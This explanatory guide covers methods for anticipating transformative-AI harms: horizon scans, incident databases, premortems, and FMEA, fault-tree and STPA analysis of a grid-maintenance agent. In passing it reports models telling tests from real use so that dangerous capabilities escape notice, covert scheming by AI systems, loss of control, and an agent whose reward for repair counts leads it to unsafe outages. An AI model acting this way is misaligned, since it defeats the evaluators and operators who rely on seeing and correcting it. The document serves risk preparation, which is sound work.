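# Identifying and preparing for the risks of transformative AI in advance

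## What preparing for AI harms in advance involves

Preparing for AI harms in advance means finding out how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious damage, and having countermeasures, plans and political agreement ready before it does. A countermeasure is anything people prepare to prevent, limit or recover from a harm. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers all do some of this work. Most of their methods are older than AI and come from safety engineering, civil defence, pandemic planning and forecasting.

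Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. People disagree about whether and when frontier AI will become transformative, and much of the preparation has to go ahead without an answer.

Most of the worry concerns four kinds of harm:

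- **Misuse:** people use AI to attack computer systems or to develop biological weapons.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and control is hard or impossible to regain.
- **Concentration of power:** whoever commands the most capable systems gains power that courts, voters and competitors can no longer check.
- **Economic disruption:** AI takes over paid work faster than workers and public finances can adjust.

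The evidence for these harms is uneven. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages. The report mentions concentration of power only in a foreword, so anyone preparing for it has less evidence to work from.

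### Basic terms, with a flood as the example

A hazard is a source or state that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet, such as a river beside a town. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives high voltage and disease-causing organisms as examples.

A risk is a possible harm, together with its likelihood and severity. For a town on a river, a risk might be a one-in-fifty chance each year that flooding closes the hospital for a month, rather than the river itself. The size of the risk depends on the town as much as on the water. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, treats disaster risk as the result of a hazard meeting people who are exposed and vulnerable to it. Two metres of water in an empty meadow does little harm. Some management standards define "risk" more broadly, as any effect of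 uncertainty on an organisation's goals, including good effects. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower safety sense, which is the useful one here.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research institute RAND, also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. A town's engineers can reasonably estimate the chance of a flood next year if they have a century of gauge readings. They face deep uncertainty if a new dam is being built in the hills, nobody knows how its operator will run it, and they disagree about how it will affect the valley. The town may also disagree about whether saving the old quarter is worth flooding the farms.

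A forecast identifies the most likely outcome, for instance that the river will probably pass four metres on Thursday. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. In one scenario, the dam fails on a January night while the main bridge is closed for repairs. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), makes the same distinction and attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios. A council that mistakes the dam scenario for a forecast will argue about whether January is realistic, and may never check whether ambulances have a second route.

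Prevention means avoiding a harm, for example by refusing permits to build on a flood plain. Preparedness means getting ready for a flood that may happen anyway. UN terminology reproduced by the Asian Disaster Reduction Center makes the same distinction, grouping preparedness with measures that limit a harm rather than avoid it. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacities that let people anticipate a disaster, respond to it and recover from it, and gives contingency planning and stockpiling as examples. For a town on the flood plain, that means sandbags, sirens and a list of people who cannot walk to high ground.

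Resilience is the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. For example, a clinic on high ground with its own generator makes a town more resilient to floods, whatever their cause. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to whole societies facing AI, because they expect that safeguards will probably fail to stop some incidents.

### The chain of tasks

The work divides into nine tasks, and most of them need something that an earlier one produces.

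| Task | In the flood town | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Walk the valley; ask residents and dam engineers what could go wrong | A list of hazards, some with no history |
| Analyse | Trace how water would get from a cracked dam to the hospital | Pathways to harm, and points where someone could interrupt them |
| Rank | Compare the pathways by likelihood and severity | A short list of risks, with a note of how unsure the order is |
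| Build scenarios | Write out several very different floods | A set of futures to test plans against |
| Choose countermeasures | Check the levee, clinic and sirens against each flood | Measures worth paying for, and the harms they leave uncovered |
| Set triggers | Pick the gauge level at which evacuation starts | A threshold with an agreed action attached |
| Plan | Assign buses, keys, phone numbers and legal powers | A written record of who acts, and on what authority |
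| Rehearse | Run the evacuation on a dry Saturday | A list of failures, which goes back to the planners |
| Keep political support | Keep both parties on the council behind the levee budget | Money and legal authority for all the other tasks |

A warning sign is an observable fact, chosen in advance, that suggests a harm is becoming more likely. A trigger is a defined level of that sign. Aid agencies already use triggers to release money. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* describes forecast-based financing, in which an agency secures funds and writes a response plan well ahead of a crisis. The money becomes available once the trigger is reached, so nobody has to argue for it in the first hours of the crisis.

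The steps in this process come from two traditions. One is risk management, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, the organisation decides how much risk it will accept. Identification produces a risk register, which lists the risks along with the assumptions and methods behind the list. In analysis, the organisation assigns each risk a level. In evaluation, it compares that level with the limits set during planning and decides whether to accept the risk or reduce it. A risk that needs reducing goes through the process again.

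The other tradition is emergency planning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets out plausible scenarios for three threats: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it examines how the US federal government would detect the threat and respond, and lists the gaps. Its recommendations include formal plans, triggers and regular drills.

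Neither tradition covers every stage. Ziosi and colleagues end with mitigation and leave monitoring and communication aside. Wasil and colleagues begin with threats that were already familiar, so their method gives little help in finding unfamiliar ones. That gap is serious because a hazard missed in the search gets no scenario, trigger or drill later on. A good rehearsal can send people back to the first stage, and Bengio and colleagues, who also tabulate methods for each stage, draw risk management as a cycle for much the same reason. Political support comes last in the table but is needed from the start, because the search itself needs funding.

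### Why AI makes the chain hard

The worst AI harms have few or no precedents. Civil aviation became safe partly because airlines and regulators track small failures closely and learn from them, but no comparable record exists for AI's gravest dangers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that loss of control lacks relevant historical data. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that drew attention. Even complete databases would be a poor guide to new kinds of failure. Many countermeasures are also too new to have a track record. Developers try to make up for the missing history by testing models before release, but these tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could escape notice.

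AI capabilities also change faster than laws and plans. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that pursue tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", so these figures are not directly comparable, but AI systems are clearly completing longer tasks. Major legislation, meanwhile, usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

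A rule can become less effective in that time. Under some regulations, the duties that apply to a model depend on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since improved results by letting models compute for longer when they answer, which a training threshold does not measure. Scenarios can become outdated too. In the background to their 2024 loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues imagined that chatbots and AI agents had more than 500 million active users. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users.

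The third difficulty is that one system has many uses. Conventional safety work begins with a product's intended use, so an engineer who knows that a pump is meant to move water can list the ways it might fail. The uses of a general-purpose model are not limited in this way. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that its developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and they find that most organisations do not list these systematically. A model that can write software can also write malware, so removing the dangerous ability may make the model less useful. Because a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, a single flaw can cause problems in all three at once. No single agency is naturally responsible for such a problem, which is why Wasil and colleagues want the US government to decide in advance what each agency will do.

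### The Collingridge dilemma

An older problem of timing underlies these difficulties. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to steer early on, when governments know too little about its effects to justify intervening. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The car is a standard example. Its pollution became obvious only when millions of cars were on the road, and by then industries and commuters depended on them.

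Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem to Collingridge's, which they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Collingridge emphasized that waiting destroys the power to act, whereas the evidence dilemma also includes the risk of acting early and getting it wrong. Someone preparing for AI harms faces both problems.

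According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s. This record does not support a strict reading of the dilemma, which would make preparing in advance pointless. In some of these successes, the technology was new but the route to harm was familiar, as when a new factory emits pollutants that chemists already understand. In others, such as nuclear power and aviation, the route was complex, but competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. The hard cases involve newly discovered routes to harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, or technologies that are diffuse and poorly defined.

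By those criteria, some AI harms are harder to prepare for than others. A pathogen designed with AI would still spread from person to person, so disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment would help against it. Loss of control would cause harm in a way that nobody has observed at scale. Economic disruption depends on what employers, workers and governments do. The uses of frontier AI are about as diffuse as a technology's can be, but relatively few organisations can produce it, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As long as that remains true, governments have a point of control somewhat like the one they have over nuclear plants.

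Collingridge offered remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to favour systems that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and to prefer decisions that they can correct later. Following this advice takes less foresight than it first appears to. A town below a dam does not need to know how the dam's operator will behave if it can still raise its levee next year. In AI, the clearest test of this advice is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues see significant research and commercial benefits in such releases, especially for people with few resources, but a developer who later discovers a danger cannot recall the copies.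 That is a reason to search for and analyse dangers before the release, while the developer can still decide against it.

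## Searching for risks that nobody has listed

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are not yet on the agenda. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, distinguishes two kinds. Exploratory scanning looks for the first signs of something new, while issue-centred scanning follows up issues that people have already identified. Exploratory scanning is harder because there are no obvious search terms for a risk that nobody has identified.

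Conservationists run one of the best-documented searches of this kind. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. The ecologist Bill Sutherland thought they could have seen the issue coming if anyone had been looking. He and his colleagues ran their first global scan for such issues in 2009 and have repeated it every year since.

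### How a scan works

The conservation scan takes several months and involves about 25 people. The same steps would work for AI with little change.

1. Set the scope. The organisers settle the question, how far ahead to look and who will use the answers. A US Forest Service team started with "natural resources and the environment", found in a trial run that this was too broad, and narrowed it to forests.
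2. Gather candidates. Participants read papers, reports and websites, go to conferences and ask around. Each then submits two to five short summaries anonymously.
3. Remove the familiar. Panels drift towards issues that are important but well known, so the organisers can ask everyone which ones they had already heard of.
4. Score anonymously. Participants judge each issue on its novelty, its plausibility and the size of its possible effects. The organisers keep roughly twice as many as they mean to publish.
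5. Discuss. Each participant first investigates about five issues that other people proposed, usually outside their own field. Outsiders have fewer preconceptions, and the experts will speak up anyway. Then the whole panel meets.
6. Score again, still in private.
7. Publish the top issues, with the reasons for choosing them.

In the latest scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), 26 panellists scored 96 issues, discussed 35 and chose 15, including the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on land use. The repeated anonymous scoring comes from the Delphi method. A newer variant of that method, the IDEA protocol, has participants debate their estimates directly.

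Sutherland and Ockendon find that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, work best in scans. In an AI scan, "Chatbots give wrong polling dates in minority languages" would therefore be a better entry than "AI could damage democracy", because somebody can check whether it is happening.

### How the first scan turned out

A decade later, the organisers reviewed their 2009 list in *Ten Years On*. Five of the 15 issues on the list, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had gone on to have widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon's summary that almost all the issues had grown in importance slightly overstates these results.

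Eleven out of 15 is still a good result, and the issues were not obvious at the time. When the organisers surveyed 12 conservation organisations in 2010, about three-quarters of the respondents had never heard of microplastics as an issue. The exercise has a budget of £9,000 a year.

The record has two weaknesses as evidence. The organisers assessed their own scan and had no other list to compare it with, so nobody knows how many of 15 topics picked by a well-read journal editor would also have grown. They also followed up only the issues they had listed, so the review did not count the ones they missed, and a scan with a high hit rate can still miss the most important issue.

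### Where to look for AI risks

Existing lists are the easiest place to start. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database built at MIT from other people's risk taxonomies, which are lists of risks sorted into categories. The team's search found 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945, stopping when machine-learning software indicated that further screening would add little, then read 91 in full and kept 43 documents. Experts' recommendations later added 31 more. By March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted by cause and by type of harm, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Many frameworks describe the same danger in different words, so the repository contains far fewer than 1,725 separate dangers.

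A scanner can use the repository to rule out familiar candidates and to see where few people have looked. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% of frameworks covered multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. Of the listed risks, 62% arise after a system's release and 13% before it. An hour spent searching the neglected areas is probably more likely to turn up something new, though those areas may not be dangerous, since the repository doesn't estimate likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents in languages other than English and lists confined to a single sector, so it would be sensible to add a hospital regulator's list or a Chinese one.

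Incident databases record harms that have already happened. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three of them and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports. The databases' contents therefore depend largely on what journalists notice.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, and a record has to survive. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of cases passed each filter, only about 12% would pass all six. A shocking chatbot reply in English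 that goes viral gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear, because no victim can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it.

Slow harms have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Companies' own disclosures add little. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Companies did warn of the relevant type of risk in their filings in 67% of cases where a system failed or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes.

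Trends in the databases are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reports increase when the public pays more attention to AI, and that coverage may decline as AI becomes routine. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases for 2024 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 estimate came from 12 entries, some of which were composites, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. These figures don't show that the danger rose five-thousand-fold.

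The entries also often lack detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases leave out activity logs and information about the systems involved, which makes it hard to work out why something went wrong. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which is about AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims, found that reports can take months to appear and proposes searching openly available sources directly.

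Incident databases are still worth reading in a search for unlisted risks, but for the unusual incidents rather than the incident counts. An incident that fits no category deserves more time than another deepfake scam.

Expert workshops can uncover risks that nobody has published. Sutherland and Ockendon have struggled to recruit people with a broad understanding of new technologies. A scan for AI risks will probably have the opposite problem, with plenty of technologists but too few people who know how a hospital ward, a benefits office or a fraud squad works in practice. Those people are likely to notice an unusual failure first.

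Automated scanning can search more material than any panel can. Since 2006 the Australian government has used a system that searches news, research and social media for signs of animal and plant disease, using terms as broad as "dead". Registered experts then sort the results. The system found a report of oyster herpes at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Analysts then learned that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

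Language models can now do much of the reading and sorting. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) propose using them to find and summarise sources while people set the scope and check the output. When the team asked Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 for different types of early signal of disease outbreaks, and then for signals that an outbreak would spread, it gave practically the same answer both times.

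Models have improved a great deal since. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 9,001 incidents, and on a sample of 100 it agreed closely with a human coder, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the model chose the type of risk from 24 fixed categories, so the test did not measure whether it could notice that an incident needs a new category. A scanner might ask the model which incidents were hardest to categorize, and have a person read those.

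### The premortem

A premortem is a way to find risks in a particular plan, whereas a horizon scan covers the wider world. *The premortem*, a review of the technique, summarises the steps that the psychologist Gary Klein set out in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

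A government team with a plan for shutting down a dangerous AI system might imagine that it is March 2029 and the system is still running. Someone on the team may then write that the plan failed because the only official who knew whom to call at the data centre retired in 2027.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In 1989 Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. Klein cited the study as showing that people became 30% better at identifying reasons correctly, which is a much stronger claim.

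Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Doing a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. That is useful if a team is overconfident, but a team can become less confident without finding the right risks.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closest to testing that. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. Senior academics scored the results, and the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, severe risks that had been missed in the real project behind the exercise.

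Premortems can also lead people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports this effect from three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again curbed overconfidence, but it did not make participants more likely to do anything to improve their results. They were individuals working on personal tasks, so the effect may be weaker in a team with a shared plan. An organiser could guard against it by asking everyone for at least one cause within the team's power, although the experiments did not test this.

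Practitioners like the method. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favoured the technique, but the site already regarded it as a success. None of the experiments involved an AI plan. A premortem is probably still worth doing, since it takes only an afternoon and Gallop and Bischoff's result came from professionals doing something close to the real task.

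### An issue with three supporters

Suppose that ten people are scanning for AI risks on behalf of a government. One of them, who runs computer systems for a group of hospitals, reports a problem with the working notes that AI agents leave in shared files for whichever agent takes over. When the hospital replaces the model, the new model reads the old one's notes and repeats its faulty behavior, so the replacement doesn't remove the fault it was meant to fix. Few of the panel have heard of this problem, so it passes the familiarity check. The issue and the scores in this example are invented.

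| Candidate | First-round scores out of 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old notes pass faults to new models | 9, 9, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Automatic translation makes official letters blander | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Fraudsters clone head teachers' voices to call school offices | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.6 | 6 |

The organisers send everything with a median of at least 4 to the workshop. The bland letters get in, and the notes do not.

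The conservation scans rank issues by their median score to reduce bias, because with a mean, one enthusiast can push a favorite issue up the list. But in this example, three people in ten think the issue is among the most serious they have seen, and the median is still 2, just as it would be if all three had given the issue a 3. The mean, 3.8, would also be too low to keep the issue on the list.

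To fix this, any issue that at least two people score 8 or higher also goes to the workshop, whatever its median score, up to a fixed number of places (say, five out of 35). Two people who scored the issue low investigate it first, and the facilitator reads out the reasons for the high and low scores without naming who gave them.

In this case, most of the low scorers had taken the issue for an ordinary software bug. The three high scorers had each watched an agent follow notes that nobody knew were there. The second-round scores are 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 2. The mean and the median are both 6, so the panel publishes the issue, along with the remaining objection that hospitals will wipe the files when they change models.

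If the discussion had left the median at 2, as it could just as easily have done, the organisers should still record the minority's reasons and an observation that would change the majority's mind, such as the same peculiar error appearing in two successive models at one hospital. (Researchers call such early signs "canaries" when they concern progress in AI.) Most minority alarms will come to nothing, but hearing one out takes perhaps a quarter of an hour.

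### How scans go wrong

A scoring rule can only rank the issues that people submit, and people who think alike tend to submit the same ones. CSER recommends a panel that varies in discipline, geography, lived experience and prior beliefs. Members of a varied panel can still talk each other into agreement, so CSER also suggests secretly asking some of them to play devil's advocate, by criticising any emerging consensus or proposing things that run against the expected trend. An open call for issues brings in people the organisers have never met. Running the same chatbot twenty times is a poor substitute for asking twenty people from different trades, because the chatbot's answers will have much more in common.

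Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking. Even a large list keeps growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that a single revision added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

Organisers can roughly estimate how many issues they have missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately and compare their lists. If one finds 40 issues, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. Together the teams have found 58, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every issue is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true, because both teams will find the obvious issues, so the number missing is probably higher. Even so, publishing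 the list with a note that at least 40 issues are missing is more honest than publishing it with no estimate.

The last failure happens after publication, when a good list of risks reaches nobody whose job is to read it. This is most likely when no decision-maker asked for the scan. A 2013 review of the British government's horizon scanning recommended shorter reports, a focus on specific areas, and backing from the people who would use the results to make decisions. It helps to involve those people when deciding what the scan will cover, because they can say what they could act on.

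It also helps to give each published issue a named owner, who must decide by a set date whether to act on it, watch it or drop it, and explain the decision in writing. For the hospital notes, the owner might be the official who buys the hospitals' software. That official could start by asking suppliers whether their agents keep such files and who can delete them.

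## Tracing how an AI system could cause harm

Hazard analysis is a structured way of working out how the hazards in a particular system could hurt someone. Analysts trace the steps between a fault or a bad decision and the damage it could do, and look for points where someone could intervene. Industry has more than 100 techniques for this, but analysts use only a few of them regularly, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015).

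Suppose a power company wants an AI agent to schedule maintenance on its grid. The agent reads sensor data, crew reports and weather forecasts, then proposes which lines to switch off for repair and when. A control-room engineer approves or rejects each proposal.

The right method depends on what the company already knows and what worries it most. If it can name the harm but not the causes, its analysts can work backwards from the harm. If it knows the parts of the system but not what might go wrong, they can work forwards from each part. If the main worry is that people and programs will make bad decisions together even though no part has failed, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is probably the best choice.

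| Method | Where analysts start | Best for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | "What if" questions about each step of a job | A quick first look with the people who do the work | Anything that nobody in the room thinks of |
| HAZOP | Guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" | A process with a clear intended behaviour | Deliberate attacks, and systems with no fixed purpose |
| Fishbone diagram | A bad outcome and groups of possible causes | Early thinking about a harm with no history | Causes that reinforce each other |
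| FMEA | Each part or step, and how it could fail | A well-documented system with distinct parts | Harm that occurs while every part works |
| Fault tree | A bad outcome, traced back to combinations of causes | Checking whether safeguards really back each other up | Gradual harms, and links between causes |
| Event tree | A triggering event, traced forwards | Working out what happens after something goes wrong | Harms with no clear trigger |
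| STPA | Who controls what, and what they know | Software, people and organisations acting together | How likely each harm is |

### Guided sessions, fishbones and FMEA

SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, is the quickest to run. A facilitator goes through the job step by step with people who know it, asking questions such as "What if the weather forecast arrives late?" HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is stricter. The team combines each quantity in the design with fixed guide words. For the number of lines out of service, "more" might lead the team to consider the agent switching off too many at once, and "no" to consider repairs that never happen.

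A fishbone diagram puts the harm at the fish's head, with possible causes branching off the spine in groups such as data, staff and rules. Ziosi and colleagues pass on earlier advice that this suits frontier AI where uncertainty is high, because people can start from the consequence. They also pass on advice from the same source against using it for competitive dynamics. If two companies each cut back on checks because the other has, the diagram can't show this loop.

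In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part of a system or step of a process could fail, why, and with what effect. Teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

Multiplying the scores has no sound basis, because a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two failures that both score 192, one with a severity of 3 (3 × 8 × 8) and one with a severity of 8 (8 × 3 × 8). Adding one point of severity raises the milder failure's score to 256 but the more severe one's to only 216.

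They also checked what two English hospital teams had overlooked when using FMEA to examine how staff gave two antibiotics. The hospitals' records contained 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years, and 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved doses staff had failed to give, which neither team had listed. A HAZOP team would probably have thought of this, since "no" is one of HAZOP's guide words. The records contained only what staff chose to report, so the teams may have missed other types of failure too.

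*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Five staff spent two hours on SWIFT and listed 61 risks. Five colleagues with similar jobs spent six hours, including lunch, on FMEA and listed 72. Fewer than half the risks on each list had a match on the other. The two-list method that ecologists use to count animals would put the total number of risks at about 146 or more, so the two sessions together probably missed at least 40.

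Different people attended each session, so some of the mismatch came from the people rather than the methods. Potts and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which two groups ran an FMEA on the same process and also found few of the same risks. A company with one day available would therefore probably learn more from two short sessions, with different staff and methods, than from one long session. Few organisations seem to combine methods. Of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 used FMEA and only 12 used two techniques.

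### A small fault tree

To build a fault tree, analysts write a bad outcome at the top and work out what could cause it. They join causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if any one is enough. Then they look for the smallest combinations of events that would produce the outcome. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile.

An event tree goes forwards from a trigger, such as a storm that brings down a power line. It branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works, and ends in a range of outcomes. A bow-tie diagram combines the two approaches, with the accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

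In this illustrative fault tree, the bad outcome is that an unsafe maintenance plan goes ahead. The company has three safeguards: a program that checks plans against fixed rules, a second AI model that reviews them, and the engineer. Each misses 10% of unsafe plans.

If the failures are independent, all three safeguards miss 0.1% of the unsafe plans (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But all three rely on the same map of the grid, which is sometimes out of date. If the map accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures, a bad map causes all three to fail at once in 1% of cases, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons in about 9%.

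```
Unsafe plan goes ahead
└─ AND
   ├─ Agent proposes an unsafe plan
   └─ All three safeguards miss it
      └─ OR
         ├─ Grid map is out of date (1%)
         └─ AND
            ├─ Rule checker fails for its own reasons (9%)
            ├─ Second AI model fails for its own reasons (9%)
            └─ Engineer fails for their own reasons (9%)
```

The chance that all three miss an unsafe plan is now about 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or 1.1%, about eleven times as high as before. A fourth safeguard that relied on the same map would reduce it only to about 1.0%. Halving how often the map is wrong would reduce it to about 0.6%, so the company should spend its money on improving the map.

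*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume that their quantities are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, for example, so an AI system that gets better at one step of a task will probably get better at the others. Modelling these links takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten.

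### STPA on the maintenance agent

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component does what its designers intended. A controller is anyone or anything that gives orders, such as a manager, an engineer or an AI agent.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the power company, these might be people going without electricity they depend on, injuries to workers, and damage to equipment.

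They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. This example has three:

- **H1:** The lines in service cannot carry the demand.
- **H2:** A line is live while a crew is working on it.
- **H3:** Worn equipment stays in service beyond its safe limit.

The list leaves out storms because the company can't control the weather, though it can control how many lines are out of service when a storm arrives.

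Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Managers set the maintenance rules. The engineer approves or rejects the agent's plans and can suspend the agent. The agent tells crews which lines to take out of service and for how long. Sensor readings and crew reports go back to the agent and the engineer.

For every order in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe, known in STPA as unsafe control actions. The table shows these for the agent's order to take a line out of service.

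| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary order | The agent never schedules the repair of a worn line | H3 |
| The controller gives an order that is unsafe in the circumstances | The agent takes a line out while its backup is also out | H1 |
| The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The agent sends the crew before the line is dead | H2 |
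| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent ends the outage while the crew is still working | H2 |

The analysts then look for causes. Suppose the agent takes a line out of service when its backup is already out. A crew might have disconnected the backup for an urgent repair and told the control room by phone, while the agent's records update only overnight. The agent's instructions might reward it for the number of repairs it completes. The engineer's screen might show one proposal at a time, so that two outages that are harmless separately never appear together. None of these causes involves a broken part, so an FMEA that went through the agent, the phone and the screen one by one could easily miss the problem.

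Finally, the analysts turn the causes into requirements that somebody can test:

- Crews must enter an urgent outage in the agent's records before they start work.
- The agent must confirm the current state of the backup line before it proposes an outage.
- The approval screen must show all the outages planned for the same period.

The engineer's orders need the same treatment, including the order to suspend the agent. If the only engineer who can give that order works only during the day, nobody can stop the agent at two in the morning. The company might therefore require that someone with the authority to suspend it always be on duty.

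The experimental evidence for STPA is modest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, but took longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no significant difference in ease of use. Counting requirements does not show whether the additional ones mattered, and experienced engineers might have got different results.

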